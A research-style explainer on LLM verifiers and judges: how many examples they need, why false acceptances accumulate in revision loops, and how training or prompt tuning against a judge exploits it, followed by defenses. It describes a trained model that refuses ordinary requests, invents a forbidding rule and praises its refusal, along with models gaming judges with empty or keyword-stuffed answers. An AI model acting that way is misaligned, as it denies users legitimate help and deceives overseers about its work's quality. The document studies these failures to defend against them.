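Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how many examples are needed to find a reliable verifier. Their simplest result assumes a finite set of |*H*| candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The learner sees solutions with the first wrong step marked, and picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on them. To be confident with probability 1 − *δ* that this candidate errs on at most a share *ε* of new solutions, the learner needs this many examples:

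(1/*ε*)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))

For 1,000 candidate prompts, a 5% error rate and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 198 solutions. But it covers only new solutions from the same source. If a model revises its answer after a rejection, the revision comes from a different source, and the verifier may face mistakes unlike any it was tested on. The model revises its answers this way in the Blocksworld loop from the second round onwards.

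A stronger guarantee would cover any solution, however unusual, as long as the problems come from the same source. Balcan and colleagues show that this is possible in two cases. In the first, each problem has only a few correct solutions, and the learner sees all of them, along with every possible wrong next step. The formula above still applies, with problems in place of solutions. Blocksworld doesn't fit this case well, because many different plans can reach the goal.

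In the second case, the learner is given one random correct solution per problem. It discards every candidate that rejects any of these solutions, then accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect candidate always remains, so the learner never accepts a wrong solution. The drawback is the number of examples. With 1,000 candidates, the bound in the proof is about 280,000 examples for a verifier that accepts at least 95% of the correct solutions on 95% of problems.

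A real set of prompts is unlikely to include a perfect one, so these figures don't carry over directly. Accepting only what several different prompts accept is still useful when false acceptances do serious harm, but it increases false rejections, as the earlier example with two critiques showed. The theory also doesn't help with unstated criteria, because it counts whatever the perfect verifier accepts as correct.

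### Remedies

#### A second seed

A second author could write a critique of the same answer without seeing the first. If only one critique mentions the missing lift, the developer has found a criterion to discuss before generating anything. The developer could also build a verifier prompt from each critique and use disagreements between the two verifiers as a warning that a person should check the case, which requires no labels.

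None of the experiments tested a second seed, but two of them suggest that it would help. The practitioners with opposite views on hashtags would have written incompatible seeds. In the medical experiment, two clinicians graded the importance of different sets of findings, and 25 of their 32 grades matched the written rubric. Where they differed from the rubric, one clinician graded lower and the other higher. A prompt based on only one clinician's judgment could reproduce that clinician's tendency to grade low or high.

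#### Expert labels on a sample

Of these remedies, only expert labels on real cases measure the verifier's errors. An expert labels a sample of the cases the verifier will judge in practice, and those labels replace VAL's verdicts in the test on fixed plans described earlier.

Experts also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The physicians did not have the source documents, so an expert who labels cases for a verifier should see everything the verifier sees.

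Adding the expert's judgments to the prompt may help less than testing the prompt against them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to bring a weaker model's grades on short stories and plans for AI safety experiments closer to those of an "expert", which was a stronger Claude model. They then trained a model against the weaker grader and measured how much of the improvement available from the expert's own grades it achieved.

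Prompts with five of the expert's full gradings mostly didn't work. Rubrics based on ten gradings gained about 35% of the available improvement, though on the safety plans they did no better than the original prompt. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's judgments gained 80% to 100%, but required thousands of gradings. Training against a grader puts more pressure on it than ordinary use does, so few-shot prompts may work better when the grader isn't used for training.

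Ye and Benton also tried choosing the most informative cases for the expert, such as those where the weaker grader's scores varied most, but random cases worked just as well. A random sample also gives unbiased error rates.

#### A different model as the judge

Switching to a judge from another model family is easy, and in the experiments described earlier, Lu and colleagues found that models gain more from checking other families' answers than their own. The switch should help most with individual mistakes, which two models are less likely to share.

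It helps less with weaknesses that all current models have. When Fox and colleagues gave two of their prompts to a Gemini model, it ordered 95% to 96% of pairs correctly for added or altered statements, but only 55% to 68% for omissions. Four leading models each mislabeled between 20% and 28% of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. All four were wrong on the same 26 proofs, whereas fewer than one shared failure would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the 26 may have wrong labels, given how often Lean seems to reject sound steps, but a developer who treats agreement between two models as confirmation would be wrong about those that are labeled correctly.

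## What happens when answers are selected or trained to pass the verifier?

A false acceptance rate measured on a fixed set of plans shows how often the verifier passes an ordinary wrong plan, but not how many of the plans a loop returns are wrong, because the loop keeps only plans that passed.

Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, so every plan it offers is wrong, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong plans. If the verifier's errors are independent, it has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of rejecting ten plans in a row and a 65% chance of accepting a wrong plan within ten rounds.

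Even when some answers are right, most of the accepted ones can be wrong if right answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 95 right answers and 190 wrong ones, so only a third of the accepted answers are right.

Generating more answers can't raise that share, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of returning a right answer when a model writes *N* answers and the system picks one of the accepted ones at random:

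(*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *a* is the chance that an answer is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted, whether right or wrong. In the example, *a* is 4.75% and *s* is 14.25%.

| Answers written | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the system returns a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 33% |

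With 100 answers, the model has almost certainly found a right one, but the system still returns a wrong one two-thirds of the time.

### False acceptances in a loop

Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes late acceptances less reliable than early ones. Suppose the model always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, and the verifier accepts every correct plan and 10% of incorrect ones.

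| Rounds | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Problems still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| 10 | 50 | 33 | 17 |

In the extreme case where revision never fixes a plan, every acceptance after the first round is wrong. Revision does fix some plans, but Bohnet and colleagues still found that false acceptances accumulated when they tracked the Blocksworld verifier over ten rounds of revision, because accepting a plan ends the loop. False acceptances were the most frequent error, and false rejections were very rare.

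The extra rounds still raised accuracy, but a plan accepted in the ninth round probably deserves less trust than one accepted in the first.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the same point about single problems. An accepted answer is more likely to be wrong when fewer of the problem's answers pass. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and half of the answers to a problem pass, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only one in 20 passes, about 39% of the accepted answers are wrong. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers also found more errors among those that had taken more attempts, and LLM judges doing the same check underestimated the errors.

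Whether to stop early depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the example with 100 problems, rounds two to ten produce wrong answers to the 28 problems still open. Those answers are harmless if someone tests the plans anyway, but harmful if a robot carries them out. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

How strict the verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar used published data on an agent that fixes software and a verifier that scores its fixes. With one attempt per issue, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because rejecting a good fix left nothing to submit. Iyengar's planning method selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

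#### A different writer

The false acceptance rate can also change when a different model writes the answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar compared the original unit tests with a more thorough set. The original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to being right, so weak tests accept more of them.

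For verifiers that give a score, resetting the threshold for each answering model may be enough. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more wrong mathematical answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. A verifier that returns only "correct" or "wrong" has no threshold to adjust, so a developer has to measure its error rates again for each new answering model.

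### Training against a judge

Unlike selection, which can only pick from the answers a model already writes, training changes what the model writes. The next three experiments use a training method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and those that score above the group's average are made more likely.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics. The only reward came from a judge that received the problem and the model's solution but no answer key. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 61% of test problems at the start.

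| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Test problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% |

The judges stayed the same, so the rates rose because the model's wrong answers became more convincing. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer in which every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

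When Wang used the true answers as the reward instead, the same model improved by about five points, so the judges caused the lack of progress. A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, did not clearly improve with either kind of reward.

#### Which weakness the model finds

The overall false acceptance rate also doesn't show which mistakes the judge accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes accept, such as a stock opening phrase with no solution after it. They predicted that the model would first exploit the kind with the highest exposure, which is how often the model writes it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. For example, a kind that the model writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time has twice the exposure of one with rates of 1% and 60%.

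The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. All 12 runs involved hard problems, where an accepted empty answer is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

The researchers had to plant these answers in the model's earlier training because it almost never wrote them otherwise. In runs without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. The result therefore shows which weakness a model will find first, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary models find one.

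#### Scoring with a stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against. Their experiment had three stages:

1. A strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. The researchers treated its scores as the truth.
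2. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate these scores. Some gave only a score, while others also learned to imitate the strong judge's reasoning.
3. They trained three models, with four to eight billion parameters, to please the smaller judges, and had the strong judge score the results on 1,000 new requests.

The models earned nearly the maximum score from whichever judge trained them. When the training judge gave only a score, the strong judge's ratings rose at first and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. When the training judge had learned to reason, the strong judge's ratings kept rising, fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

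The answers that received those ratings were useless. A Llama model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising the refusal. The strong judge accepted the invented rule and gave the answers high scores. The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt several times to target this pattern, but it still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. These judges are from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

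Agreement with the strong judge on ordinary answers did not predict the failures that appeared in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Training against the 14-billion-parameter judge produced answers that the strong judge rated low, while training against the 4-billion-parameter judge produced worthless answers that received high ratings.

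### Prompts tuned to a judge

Tuning a prompt can also fit answers to a judge, without training. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with questions from Swiss law exams. In each of six rounds, a model answered the questions, a judge scored the answers, and the model used the low-scoring ones to revise its own instructions. They used two judges, a strict one (DeepSeek-V3) and a lenient one (Qwen3-32B).

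The researchers then scored each prompt with both judges on 2,541 new questions. Averaged over four answering models, the gains over the original prompt were:

| | Scored by the strict judge | Scored by the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with the strict judge | +4.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Tuned with the lenient judge | +6.7 points | +5.7 points |

For three of the four models, prompts tuned with the lenient judge did better than those tuned with the strict judge, even when the strict judge scored them. The strict judge's feedback led to narrow prohibitions and rules about particular cases, such as which articles of the criminal code to leave out of a defamation question. The lenient judge's feedback led to general advice on how to structure a legal analysis, which is useful whoever does the grading.

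The experiment used only one judge of each kind, so it can't separate strictness from other differences between the two models. Lawyers also didn't grade the answers independently. The researchers reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found better legal analysis, but real improvement was most likely in those cases. For a verifier prompt, the result is a reason to examine the changes suggested in the critiques, but a poor reason to tolerate false acceptances.

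Sometimes tuning raises the scores without adding substance to the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that identified which keywords a judge favored, then raised the scores by having the model begin every explanation with a meaningless standard paragraph full of them.

### Testing an agent's explanations

Verifiers that check reasons have similar weaknesses. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studied an agent that designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices. If the agent claims an input matters, the verifier removes that input, retrains the system and measures how much accuracy drops. The score is roughly the average drop over all claims.

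Lee and colleagues tested four ways this could go wrong:

- **The verifier may give no signal.** This happens when it finds no claim it can test, or when every drop in accuracy is too small to count. It was a minor problem here, affecting at most 9.3% of cases on any dataset.
- **The verifier may have too little influence to matter.** In the original set-up, its contribution to the agent's objective was less than 9% of the normal variation in accuracy. The absence of cheating there showed nothing about whether the verifier could withstand it.
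- **The agent could make fewer claims.** If four of eight claims are about things that matter, dropping the other four doubles the average without changing the system. The agent never discovered this trick, even when the researchers made the verifier's weight much larger. When told to make fewer claims, it did so on four of six datasets. But each run was short and the feedback didn't mention the number of claims, so a longer search might find the trick.
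- **The agent could test claims before submitting them.** With this access, it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed on four of six datasets, though most of these changes were small. On one of the four, its explanations clearly did worse on data the verifier had not used, and part of that decline may come from how the score treats small systems.

The planner in the Blocksworld loop has similar access, since it receives each critique before revising. It could fix the plan or change it until the verifier no longer detects the fault. Bohnet and colleagues' results suggest that it often fixed the plan, but a rising acceptance rate alone can't show which happened.

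### Defenses

#### Auditing accepted answers

The most direct defense is to run the external validator on a random sample of the answers that the verifier accepted, to estimate the share that are wrong. If 10 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the 95% interval for the true share is about 6% to 17%. It makes sense to sample more heavily from late rounds, because false acceptances are more common there.

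Sampling is for when each check takes an expert's time or requires someone to translate the problem into PDDL, but it can miss rare failures. A trick that appears in 1% of accepted answers has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

The audit has to be frequent during training. In Wang's experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the model being trained needed only about 37 steps to get the judge to accept half of the wrong answers it would previously have rejected.

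#### Voting

Voting over several critiques helps less when they share mistakes. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong plans and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five reduces this to 0.9%, and the chance of a false acceptance within ten rounds falls from 65% to 8%. If it accepts the same 10% of wrong plans every time, voting doesn't reduce either figure.

Real judges are somewhere in between. Iyengar compared one vote with nine, drawing each vote from a pool of eight LLM judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of right answers returned by 1 to 5 points. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, nine votes raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. The share of right answers returned hardly changed.

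In Blocksworld, using five verifier votes improved the final plans, so at least some of the verifier's errors were not shared across votes. Before adding votes, a developer can have the verifier critique the same wrong plans several times and count how many it accepts every time.

#### Exemplars from accepted errors

An audit also produces a list of wrong answers that fooled the verifier. Correct critiques of those answers can become new exemplars, which fill the gap that the verdict filter leaves.

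Fixing one weakness in a verifier may only lead the model to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one kind of empty answer, and in all four the model exploited another kind. Liu and colleagues tried warning their judge about invented rules, but the warnings didn't work. This is also discouraging, though they used instructions instead of worked examples.

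The verifier prompt can also overfit to the collected errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge prompt tuned on a small subset of the data reached 80% agreement with human labels on that subset, but only 51.9% on the full set. Each revised prompt should therefore be tested on new answers, including correct ones, because warnings about past errors may increase false rejections.

#### A separate judge for evaluation

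The judge that provides the reward should not also measure the result. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the judge during training and generally used the larger GPT-5 for evaluation. Two people also labeled 120 cases each to check the judges that detected cheating.

A separate judge catches tricks that work only on the training judge, but not those that exploit weaknesses both judges share. The tricks learned from the score-only judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were of the first kind. Shared weaknesses were likely with the smaller reasoning judges, which had learned from the strong judge's reasoning, but GPT-4.1 had no such connection and still accepted the invented rules. The evaluation judge also stops being independent if a developer repeatedly picks the prompt or model it scores highest.

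Some of the evaluation should therefore come from the external validator, or from people where no validator exists. Even a brief look at the answers can reveal that a model is relying on a trick. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the Llama model's highly rated answers and found the same trick in all of them.
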